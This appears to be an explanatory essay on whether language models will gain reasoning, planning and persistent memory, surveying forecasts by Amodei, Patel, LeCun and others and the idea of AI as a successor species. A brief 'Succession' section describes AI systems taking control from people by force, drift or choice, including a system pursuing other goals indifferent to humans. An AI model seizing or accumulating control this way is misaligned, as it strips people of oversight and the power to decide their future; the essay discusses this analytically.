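# When AI models might gain planning, reasoning and persistent memory, and whether that would make them a successor species

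## The three missing abilities and the idea of a successor species

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Since 2022, researchers have said that such models lack reasoning, planning and persistent memory. They disagree about when models will gain these abilities, and some think that systems of this kind never will. The answer matters to an older idea that machines with the full range of human mental abilities could replace people in deciding the future, which would make them a kind of successor species.

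### How a deployed model works

A network's weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. The developer normally leaves them unchanged after training. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), notes that the same weights therefore serve millions of people with different histories and contain nothing that distinguishes one person from another.

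Anything particular to one conversation therefore has to reach the model as text. The instructions, the user's messages, any documents and the replies so far are all in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure it in tokens, or pieces of words. To produce a reply, the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the text in the window. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Sébastien Bubeck, who then led a machine-learning group at Microsoft, described GPT-4 as "producing words one by one" on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023).

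The memory gap exists because the context window empties when a session ends and the weights are unchanged, so nothing of the session survives. The planning gap is a bit subtler. The loop has no separate step that compares several courses of action before the model outputs the first token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) wrote in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that people imagine plans and backtrack through them before acting, and that such strategies are "not explicitly built into the backbone" of a language model.

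A model could still gain an ability that is "not explicitly built in". The probability of any sequence of tokens is the product of the probability of each token given the ones before it, so a good enough next-token predictor could in principle reproduce any text, including everything a perfect planner would write. Sceptics reply that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or more than 86%. But software around the model could check each step and back up after a mistake, so Bachmann and Nagarajan did not think this objection identified the main problem. They traced that problem to training, where the network sees the correct answer up to some point and only has to supply the next token.

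Their demonstration used a map in which several paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. The networks had to write out the right path, starting from the centre. Each step after the first is easy to predict from the one before it, because there is only one way to continue. The networks quickly learned to do this, and the training data then gave them too little help with the first step, the only one that requires looking ahead. After training on 200,000 examples, they picked the right path about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers had them write the path backwards from the goal, which involves no choices, even networks trained from scratch learned the task.

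Those were small models, including GPT-2, and they had to answer immediately. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and can use those steps to work backwards from the goal before choosing a first move. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the limits of a current system as a whole, but it still clearly shows what token prediction lacks when a model can't work through the problem first.

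### What would count as having each ability

"Planning", "reasoning" and "persistent memory" are all vague terms, and a claim that a model "can't really plan" is hard to dispute unless somebody specifies what a model that could plan would do.

Reasoning here means reaching a conclusion that the input does not state, by steps that each follow from earlier ones. A fair test uses problems too new to be in the training data, then changes the names and numbers and checks whether accuracy drops. The first condition is hard to meet. Bubeck pointed out in the same podcast that outsiders did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, and that "it might have seen everything". Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench test set to reveal whether the test had leaked into a model's training data, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

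Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and revising it when something goes wrong. Testing the choice of actions requires a task where the right first move depends on a later one, and the map with many paths is about the smallest such task. Bubeck's favourite was to take a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and change one digit so that the total changes in a specified way. A person tries one digit after another before answering. GPT-4 answered without trying alternatives first, then produced justifications for its wrong answer because the mistake was now part of the text it was working from. Revision needs a separate test, in which the examiner disrupts the task midway, for example by removing a tool or closing a route, and checks whether the system changes its plan.

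Persistent memory is information or skill that a system keeps and uses after a session ends. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) describes it as retaining and integrating information "across interactions, tasks, and time horizons". An easy test is to tell the system something, close the session, open a new one and ask about it. A much harder test is to give it fifty tasks of the same kind over several weeks and see whether it does the fiftieth better than the first, without getting worse at anything else. The harder test requires what researchers call continual learning. A system could pass the easy test and fail the hard one, and a good part of the disagreement about memory comes from people having different tests in mind.

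### Three things called memory

It also comes from using the word "memory" for three mechanisms. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) separates the context window, external storage and the weights, and *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) reports that much the same division is usual in the field.

The context window is a model's working memory. *AI-native Memory* (2024) compares the model to a computer's processor and the window to its RAM; lasting memory would be the disk. Developers can make the window very large, but it still empties at the end of a session. Responses also get slower and less coherent as the window fills, according to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*. Summarising the older text frees up room but permanently discards some details.

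Stored notes are the disk. During a session the software writes facts to a file or database; in a later session it searches that store and pastes whatever looks relevant into the window. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts this into a formula, which in simplified form is

y ~ f_θ(x ⊕ ψ(M; q))

Here x is the current input, M is the store of notes, ψ(M; q) is what the search q retrieves from M, ⊕ joins the input and the retrieved notes, and θ is the weights. The output y can change from one day to the next because M has changed, but θ stays the same, so the same network reads the notes however much they grow.

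The remaining kind of memory is stored in the weights, which the developer changes by training the network further on the new material. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains why few products do this. Nobody can locate a fact such as a user's birthday in the weights, deleting it on request is an unsolved problem, and each new fact requires another round of training. Training on something new can also make a network lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Most deployed agents therefore rely on notes that people can inspect. In August 2026, Akinrele and colleagues still found memory "largely external to the model", though the field is broadening. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey from October, treats memory for agents that evolve with experience as a separate family, alongside memory inside and outside the weights.

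*A Definition of AGI* (2025) in effect says that notes and other workarounds should not count as memory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most cognitive work, and the paper breaks this down into ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and close to zero on long-term memory storage. The paper calls giant context windows a "contortion", meaning a strength used to cover for a weakness. One real remedy it suggests is a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 0 on all three storage tests in the component scores listed in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). The zeros partly reflect what the scorers decided to measure, since an assistant with a decent notes file can pass the easy test above. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the question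 of whether looking something up counts as remembering it applies to newer models too.

### Where the list came from

In March 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Its main claim, quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), was that the model "is a significant step towards AGI". The paper also listed shortcomings. According to WinBuzzer's summary (2023), GPT-4 could not retain new information or update itself as the world changed, and it had trouble with tasks that require forward planning or a sudden leap of insight. Several other shortcomings were listed, including made-up facts. On the podcast, Bubeck said two gaps kept GPT-4 from being AGI in the full sense. It had no memory, so every session was "a completely fresh tabula rasa", and it was hard to teach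 it new concepts.

Bubeck and colleagues counted reasoning among GPT-4's core strengths, rather than listing it as a missing ability. Some critics thought the paper was closer to publicity than research, and Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That is a reason to discount the paper's headline claim, but much less of a reason to discount the shortcomings it reported, because Microsoft had no commercial motive to invent them.

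Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put reasoning on the list. At a Meta event in London, he named four things that "current AI systems can't do": reasoning, planning, persistent memory and understanding the physical world (The Next Web, *Meta’s AI chief*, 2024). BTW Media's *OpenAI and Meta to launch AI models with ‘reasoning’ capabilities* dates the event to 9 April 2024. LeCun had given the same four a month earlier, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and he gave them again at a World Economic Forum session, so this was a settled position. He concluded that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, which is a much bigger claim than the list itself.

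Other people who repeat LeCun's list tend to leave out the physical world, which he ties to planning. According to The Next Web, he wants systems with a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what an action will do. Such a system could work out where a chair would end up if someone pushed it left or right, and use that prediction to plan.

That same week the *Financial Times* reported that Meta and OpenAI expected to supply much of what he said was missing. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told the paper that Meta was working on getting models "actually to reason, to plan . . . to have memory", as OODA Loop reproduced it. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the next generation of GPT would make progress on "hard problems" such as reasoning, and called existing systems "pretty narrow". Digital Watch's *New OpenAI and Meta AI models close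 to human-like reasoning* describes models that "search over possible answers" and work out the consequences of a plan before carrying it out. This describes a planning step but gives no test or threshold, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether either company did what it said it would.

In the same week, LeCun and Pineau, who worked at the same company, agreed on which abilities were missing but disagreed about whether to build them into "these models".

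### Succession

In a successor scenario, AI systems replace humans as the agents that decide the future. This could happen by force, by drift or by choice. In the first case, AI systems take control against people's will. Researchers who take this possibility seriously mostly have in mind a system that pursues some other goal and is indifferent to the people in its way, whereas films usually make the machines malicious. In the second, nobody decides to transfer control, but companies, governments and households hand over one task after another because the machines do it better or more cheaply, until people can no longer take the tasks back. In the third, people transfer control deliberately, perhaps because they trust the machines to do better or think of them as heirs.

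These routes probably require different abilities. It is hard to see how a system could seize and keep power without planning over long periods and remembering what it was doing. Drift requires less, since each system only has to be good enough at its assigned job. A handover by choice depends partly on people's beliefs about the machines, which could be wrong.

The best-known early version of the idea is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* collection). The mechanism he described is mostly gradual drift, though "usurped" suggests force. In his account, human culture is already stored largely outside our genes, in brains, libraries and computers, and machines do more of the work of maintaining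 it every year. Once machines can also maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can continue without human biology. Moravec also liked the idea of people choosing to create their successors. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved by Elon University, he proposed that people "build new children", specifically "robot children", better suited to modern conditions than we are. He also predicted that by 2040 there would be no job that people do better than robots.

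According to the publisher's description of *Mind Children* on LibraryThing, Moravec expected machines to reach human equivalence "within forty years", so by about 2028. He later explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) how he had arrived at his dates. In 1974 he put the brain at roughly a trillion operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, and he had raised his estimate to twenty years, assuming the kind of effort that goes into weapons laboratories. For *Mind Children* he started from the retina, which he reckoned at a billion operations per second, and scaled up by the number of neurons to 10 trillion for the whole brain. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion,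 but computing costs had started to fall faster, so the date stayed at about 2030, now for a $1,000 machine.

All of these dates are for hardware. Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas (he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins). By 2004 several supercomputers had passed the 10 trillion mark, one of which had cost only about $6 million. None was running anything like a human mind, though Moravec noted that roboticists could not get time on them. This still seems to support McCarthy, at least against the idea that enough computing power is sufficient. A list of missing abilities fits his view, because it specifies what a machine has to do without specifying how fast it has to run.

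Calling AI models a "species" is an analogy, and it misleads if taken literally. Animals breed and pass on their genes with small random changes, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights and run thousands of identical copies at the same time. The next generation of models comes from a training run, and the company that pays for the run decides what to change. The analogy holds only in the sense that one kind of agent would take over a position that another kind used to hold.

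Two questions remain. The first is when, if ever, AI systems will have reasoning, planning and persistent memory by tests that a sceptic would accept. The second is what would follow if they did. Moravec's machines took over because they could think as well as people and could also repair, copy and improve themselves without help. A system might have all three missing abilities and still need people to repair, copy and improve it.

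## The view that present methods will supply all three within a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI companies already have most of the methods they need. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017. According to this hypothesis, progress depends mostly on the amount of computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a training goal that still works as everything else grows, while clever new techniques matter little. If he is right, reasoning, planning and memory don't each need their own invention.

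### Training on tasks with checkable results

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives it tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or adding a missing feature to a piece of software. The model makes many separate attempts at each task. The program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful ones more likely.

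Patel doubts that present methods will be enough, but he explains the case for them clearly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Companies build thousands of varied practice settings, called environments, containing millions of checkable tasks. A model can sometimes complete a short task by luck or recall, but on a long task it will make mistakes, and it usually earns the reward only if it notices and fixes them. Training should therefore strengthen the habits of planning ahead and recovering from errors. If the tasks are varied enough, those habits should carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained on, and so should the habit of learning from new information within a session. The hoped-for result is a system that can work on an open-ended problem for weeks.

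This kind of training avoids the fault that Bachmann and Nagarajan found in ordinary next-token training, because the network has to write the whole path itself and a wrong first step loses the reward. (It does have to find the right path by chance now and then, or there is nothing to reinforce.)

Patel estimates that models in training learn from examples a millionth as efficiently as people do. Proponents of the view reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so how quickly the model learns within a session matters more.

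Amodei's evidence that more training keeps helping is a pattern that other companies have reported for maths contests and that he says Anthropic sees on a wide range of tasks. Scores rise with the logarithm of training time:

score ≈ a + b log T

Here T is the training time, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in T adds the same number of points, so progress is predictable but gets expensive quickly. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, has no publicly known scaling law, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust.

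Better scores on practised tasks don't show that a model will improve at others. To argue that it will, Amodei points to pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, which did not help much with other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web, and Amodei recalls that when given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, a crude linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as companies extend it from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

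Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asked why companies were paying for lessons in Excel and web browsing if their models would soon learn like people. Amodei answered in February that the lessons are meant to produce general skill, and that nobody is trying to cover every task, just as nobody tried to cover every possible sentence in pre-training. That seems coherent insofar as the analogy holds, but he didn't say how much variety would be enough.

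### Months of work in the context window

Reinforcement learning stops before the model reaches its users, so the model can't learn a particular user's job that way. Proponents of this view rely on the context window instead. Employers often say that a new employee is not worth the cost for the first six months, which suggests that people have to learn on the job to become competent. But if the context window could hold a record of those six months, a model could read it and act on it without any change to its weights.

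Amodei thinks programming already works this way. A person may need six months to understand a large codebase, whereas a model reads it into its context window and starts work. Patel objected that programmers are unusual in having a codebase, which serves as a written memory of the job. Amodei took this as support for his view, reasoning that reading is enough wherever a good record exists.

So Patel and Amodei disagree partly about how much of the knowledge used in other jobs is recorded. Patel's example was his own video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei answered that a model with full use of a computer could study the old interviews, the history of edits and the public's reactions, and could question Patel and his staff. A model could probably learn a lot of what an editor knows that way, though it's less clear that it could learn taste.

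The context window would also have to grow. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Amodei estimates that he would take days or weeks to read a million words, so current windows fall well short of six months' experience. He said on the *Big Technology Podcast* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025) that nothing prevents a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He regards the remaining difficulty as one of engineering, because the system has to keep intermediate results for every token in its chips' memory.

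Amodei said that models get worse as the context window fills because a company may train them on shorter texts than they later have to handle. Patel asked why, if practice on short texts doesn't carry over to long ones, we should expect practice at office tasks to carry over to building a company. He allowed that he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, since a company can train on longer texts. Still, this is a case where models did not automatically generalise from their training.

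Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, put the case more boldly in the summer of 2025. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he wrote that if companies just keep scaling their systems, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He expects the mechanism to be different, and compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. In the comments on his newsletter, Interconnects, someone who appears to be Lambert wrote, "We don't actually have to update the weights". The same commenter conceded that the kind of learner Patel wants "would be a better AI", but questioned its relevance if it is 20 years away.

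Models seem to be getting better at using their stored notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes earlier models that brought up irrelevant notes. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 still did this with a note about apples, while Claude ignored the note. This is one person's informal comparison, and ignoring an irrelevant note is much easier than doing the fiftieth task better than the first.

Amodei doesn't rely entirely on the context window. On the *Big Technology Podcast* he mentioned methods that update the weights, in which a model learns within each episode and an outer loop of training learns across episodes. He also argued that AI could transform the economy even if nobody solved memory, because ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never absorb another textbook would still make many breakthroughs. That may be true, but it is no reason to expect persistent memory soon.

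### What the dates refer to

Most of Amodei's dates are for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel laureates in intellect and can use the same computer interfaces as people. In February 2026 he was 90% confident that this would happen within ten years, though later in the same conversation he said 95% or 99%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years, which would mean between early 2027 and early 2029. He expected an AI video editor as good as a person with six months' experience to arrive at the same time. He expected AI to handle programming from start to finish in one or two years.

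Only one of his dates is for an ability on the list. He saw "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two (by early 2028), in the sense of a single model learning on the job. His colleague Sholto Douglas named 2026.

Patel asked why someone with such short timelines didn't buy more computing power. Amodei said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough to support a trillion dollars of revenue and the revenue came a year late (also reported in Fortune, 2026). He was much less sure how fast customers would pay than how fast the technology would improve. This is consistent with his forecast, but it makes Anthropic's spending weaker evidence of his confidence than his words are.

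On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that models still needed people's help to build the next generation but might soon do it alone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its safeguards. His February dates could therefore slip because companies choose to slow down, even if the methods work as he expects.

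Lambert's forecast is vaguer. He expected the way models pick up context to "start to appear magical" within 18 months, or by about early 2027, but it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a plan to build an automated AI researcher, with an intern-level assistant due by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information attributes a more exact date, March 2028, to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November follow-up,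 OpenAI still described its agents' performance as uneven.

Harvey understood that the 2028 system would handle entire research projects autonomously. In September, OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision", which could be a much easier goal, depending on how much supervision it needs. OpenAI's description didn't mention lasting memory. A supervised researcher might manage with notes and a long context window, so OpenAI could meet its goal without showing whether a model can learn on the job.

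### The argument from past obstacles

*Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that people used to say language models think in a single pass and can't carry out long chains of reasoning. Reasoning models now produce such chains, then review and extend them. In July 2025 Amodei told the *Big Technology Podcast* that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years before and "turned out just to be RL", or reinforcement learning. He said Anthropic might already have evidence that continual learning was a similar problem and would be solved by "scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things".

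This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a limit must be permanent because current models have it, but it is much weaker evidence about dates. Models improved at reasoning fastest in maths and code, where a program can check the answers. It is much harder to check whether a model has drawn the right lessons from six months at a company. Memory is also an older problem. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. And a "slightly different way of thinking" might turn out to be a new method. The precedent is stronger evidence that researchers will find a method that works than that they already have one.

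The same history also suggests that the current list of missing abilities may be incomplete, as earlier lists seem to have been. Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that researchers keep solving what they thought were the last bottlenecks, including general understanding and reasoning, "and yet we still don't have AGI".

Long trends can also end. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) retells a story about airliners. By the mid-1960s they had been getting faster for many years, so some people thought commercial space travel was close. Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its planned supersonic airliner, but the supersonic plane never flew, and most passengers today travel at about the speed of a 747. In July 2025, Amodei himself gave a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving in the next two years. Most of that period has passed, and they haven't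 stopped.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

Patel mainly objects that a task must be "grindable" as well as have checkable results. By this he means that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. A developer can run a thousand copies on one programming problem, each in an identical copy of the software, and find out which moves helped. But it can't have a thousand copies try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

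He thinks this is an underrated reason why models have learned to operate computers more slowly than they have learned maths and code. Developers can get around it by building replicas of Slack or Gmail, and he expects fast progress once models can build the replicas themselves. Progress already seems to have been decent, since Amodei recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

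A court case, a financial market or an election is much harder to copy. To practise running a business, a model would have to run one, perhaps for years, and it would get only one result and couldn't repeat the attempt with one decision changed. People can learn from such scarce experience, but Patel thinks models can't, because they learn so little from each example in training.

Supporters of this view reply that models won't need to practise these tasks, because general skill will carry over from the tasks they can practise. Patel gave two examples of how much would have to carry over. A model in Texas in 1948 would have to give Lyndon Johnson better advice about winning his Senate seat than Johnson could give himself, and a model with $100 million in 2002 would have to build SpaceX. Amodei says that substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones is already visible,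 and he is "almost sure" it will go far enough. But he reserves about five percentage points of doubt for tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

His examples are tasks whose results are hard to check. An election has a clear result, but it is hard to learn from because it happens only once. A model could carry its skill over to tasks that can't be checked and still be bad at learning from one slow, expensive attempt.

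Founders get better at running a business by running it, without rehearsing it thousands of times first. A model with the company's whole record in its long context window might do the same, provided that it learns well enough within a single very long session. Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether even a trillion dollars' worth of practice environments would produce a model that can learn this way.

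## The view that learning on the job is the missing piece

Patel's position lies between Amodei's and the view that language models are a dead end. He accepts that models can reason. "It's actually reasoning!" he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, after reading the intermediate steps of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. He also admired how a coding agent could turn a vague description into a working application in ten minutes, which takes at least some planning. But he thinks models' main limitation is that they can't get better at a job by doing it.

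### What a worker learns in six months

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast. He asked models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him one passage at a time. These are short tasks that involve only text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He accepted that a model might start out better than an average person. But people improve because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice, and he thinks this matters more to their usefulness than raw intelligence.

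Models do improve within a session. The first four paragraphs a model drafted for him would be bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the result, its next suggestions would be good. When the session ended, the model would lose what it had learned about his style.

Patel's favourite illustration is a saxophone lesson. A child learns by trying to play, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Patel imagines instead that each student gets one attempt, then leaves and writes notes for the next student, who has also never played. He doubts that any notes would let a student play well on the first try. He used this example in June 2025 and again in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026).

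He gave a more ordinary example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which summarises a long session to free up room. It would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that mistake, but no summary can convey the skill of playing the saxophone. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how much office work requires skills that a summary can't convey, which he hasn't measured.

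He therefore expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in June 2025. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on each task.

In mid-2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that some ordinary extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had turned that training into an easy-to-use product. He also thought models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused. As models get less confused, an inability to learn should account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

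### The gap in training data

Patel's second argument is that models need far more data than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Companies train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though his figures give a range from 50,000 times to more than a million.

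The gap continues after pre-training. According to Patel, companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for skills like polishing a Word document. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task.

Some people reply that evolution did our pre-training for us. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could have found a good way of learning, but it had nowhere to store that much learned content. Others point out that larger models need less data, and that the brain has more connections than any current model has weights. For this he uses the standard formula for how a model's prediction error L falls as it grows:

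L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Because the terms are added, making the model infinitely large removes only the middle one. If a developer has balanced size and data well, the last two terms are about equal, so removing one lets the other double without increasing the total error. With β at about 0.3, D can then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, which matches Patel's figure but is far too little to close the gap.

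This argument against relying on size alone seems right, but it doesn't rule out a better learning method. It also concerns learning during training, so it is weak evidence about how fast a trained model learns within a session.

Patel concedes that the gap may not matter much commercially, because many office tasks are common enough for a company to train on them in advance and still make money. The gap matters for problems that nobody prepared the model for, and he thinks many jobs, including software engineering, produce such problems daily. He says the companies plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers find a way to learn from less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* supports this plan and concludes that a shortage of data would slow very rapid progress without stopping it. However, the plan relies on AI systems that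 are poor at learning from scarce data to find a better way of doing it.

### Getting experience into the weights

Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2026 that serving customers takes 30–50% of an AI company's computing power, and that almost none of that work improves the model. He thinks this wastes the most valuable data, because a model can only learn through use what organisations want from it and which mistakes it tends to make. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

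Amodei would put the experience in a very long context window. Patel objects that a record that grows with every user and every month can't scale, and that people don't learn this way. A brain compresses what it learns, which helps it apply the lesson to new cases. A few people can recite tables of random numbers years after seeing them, and he thinks a model's recall of its context window is more like this than like ordinary learning.

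Patel seems to oversimplify the biology when he says that people have no separate store for recent experience. Transformer describes such a store, the hippocampus, which records new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. Park (2026) explains in *Position* that the hippocampus also helps turn temporary memories into lasting ones in the cortex. An AI system that kept notes during the day and trained on them at night would be closer to this arrangement than a model that updated its weights after every sentence.

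Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described something similar in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. In his scenario, developers add a round of training every week, and later every day, increasingly on data from real work. Greenblatt also saw no difference in kind between such training and human learning. People notice what went well or badly and adjust, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning if they got better at judging their own work and learned more from each example.

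Park goes further than Patel, arguing that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning can't arise without a memory system like the hippocampus. If Park is right, the lack of such a system would explain all three gaps. But reasoning models have improved a great deal without one. Park replies that their written steps only look like reasoning and are closer to operating an abacus. This reply makes it hard to say what a model could do that would count against the theory.

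### Dates

In June 2025 Patel said he would take an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He would take the same bet that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. His example of the second was an AI video editor as good as a person with six months' experience, which Amodei gives even odds of arriving by early 2029.

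In December 2025, Patel wrote, again for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that the human-level kind might take another 5 to 10 years. That range includes his earlier estimate of 2032, so his forecast had barely changed. In August 2026 he predicted what would follow from continual learning but gave no date for its arrival.

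Patel is very uncertain about when AGI will arrive. He thinks the computing power used to train the best models, which has grown more than fourfold a year, can't keep growing at that rate after about 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he expects the chance of it arriving in any given year to fall sharply.

Kokotajlo told Patel that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning, which he gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that an advance that seems due in 2032 would arrive in the same year as the speed-up. Their disagreement about memory is therefore mostly about how much automation can speed up research.

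Other researchers who share Patel's doubts have mostly given dates for AGI, which isn't the same thing. On 17 October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, appeared on Patel's podcast under the headline that AGI was "still a decade away", or about 2035. He called the remaining problems "tractable" but difficult. On 25 November Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck and said the field was moving from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research". This contradicts Amodei's view that clever new techniques matter little.

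Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", or around 2031 (quoted in Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*). Saying that AGI "could" arrive by then is a weaker claim than giving it even odds, so his date isn't directly comparable with Patel's.

A similar view may be influential at the Chinese company DeepSeek. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that a transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes continual learning as a major unsolved problem and a step towards AGI. The transcript is supposedly from a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, and it attributes no predicted date to Liang. *National Business Daily*, which obtained the Chinese record, said that an institution involved in DeepSeek's investment had confirmed the meeting and found the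 contents credible. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. The English version is weak evidence of Liang's views because it was transcribed automatically and doesn't identify the speakers.

### A score with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI*, whose first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, tries to measure how far models' abilities are from those of a well-educated adult. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points divided among narrower skills. People judge whether a model can do the tasks for each skill, and the AGI score is the sum of the points.

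| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The pattern fits the view that models can now reason but can't build on experience. GPT-5 even got zero for "adaptation", a small part of the reasoning score in which a model has to work out an unstated rule from feedback on its attempts.

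The memory tests, however, only require the system to recall things like the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of the user's draft novel or a grocery list. None of them requires it to get better with practice, so even a perfect score would not show that it could learn a skill such as playing the saxophone.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, so the total for a current model is unknown.

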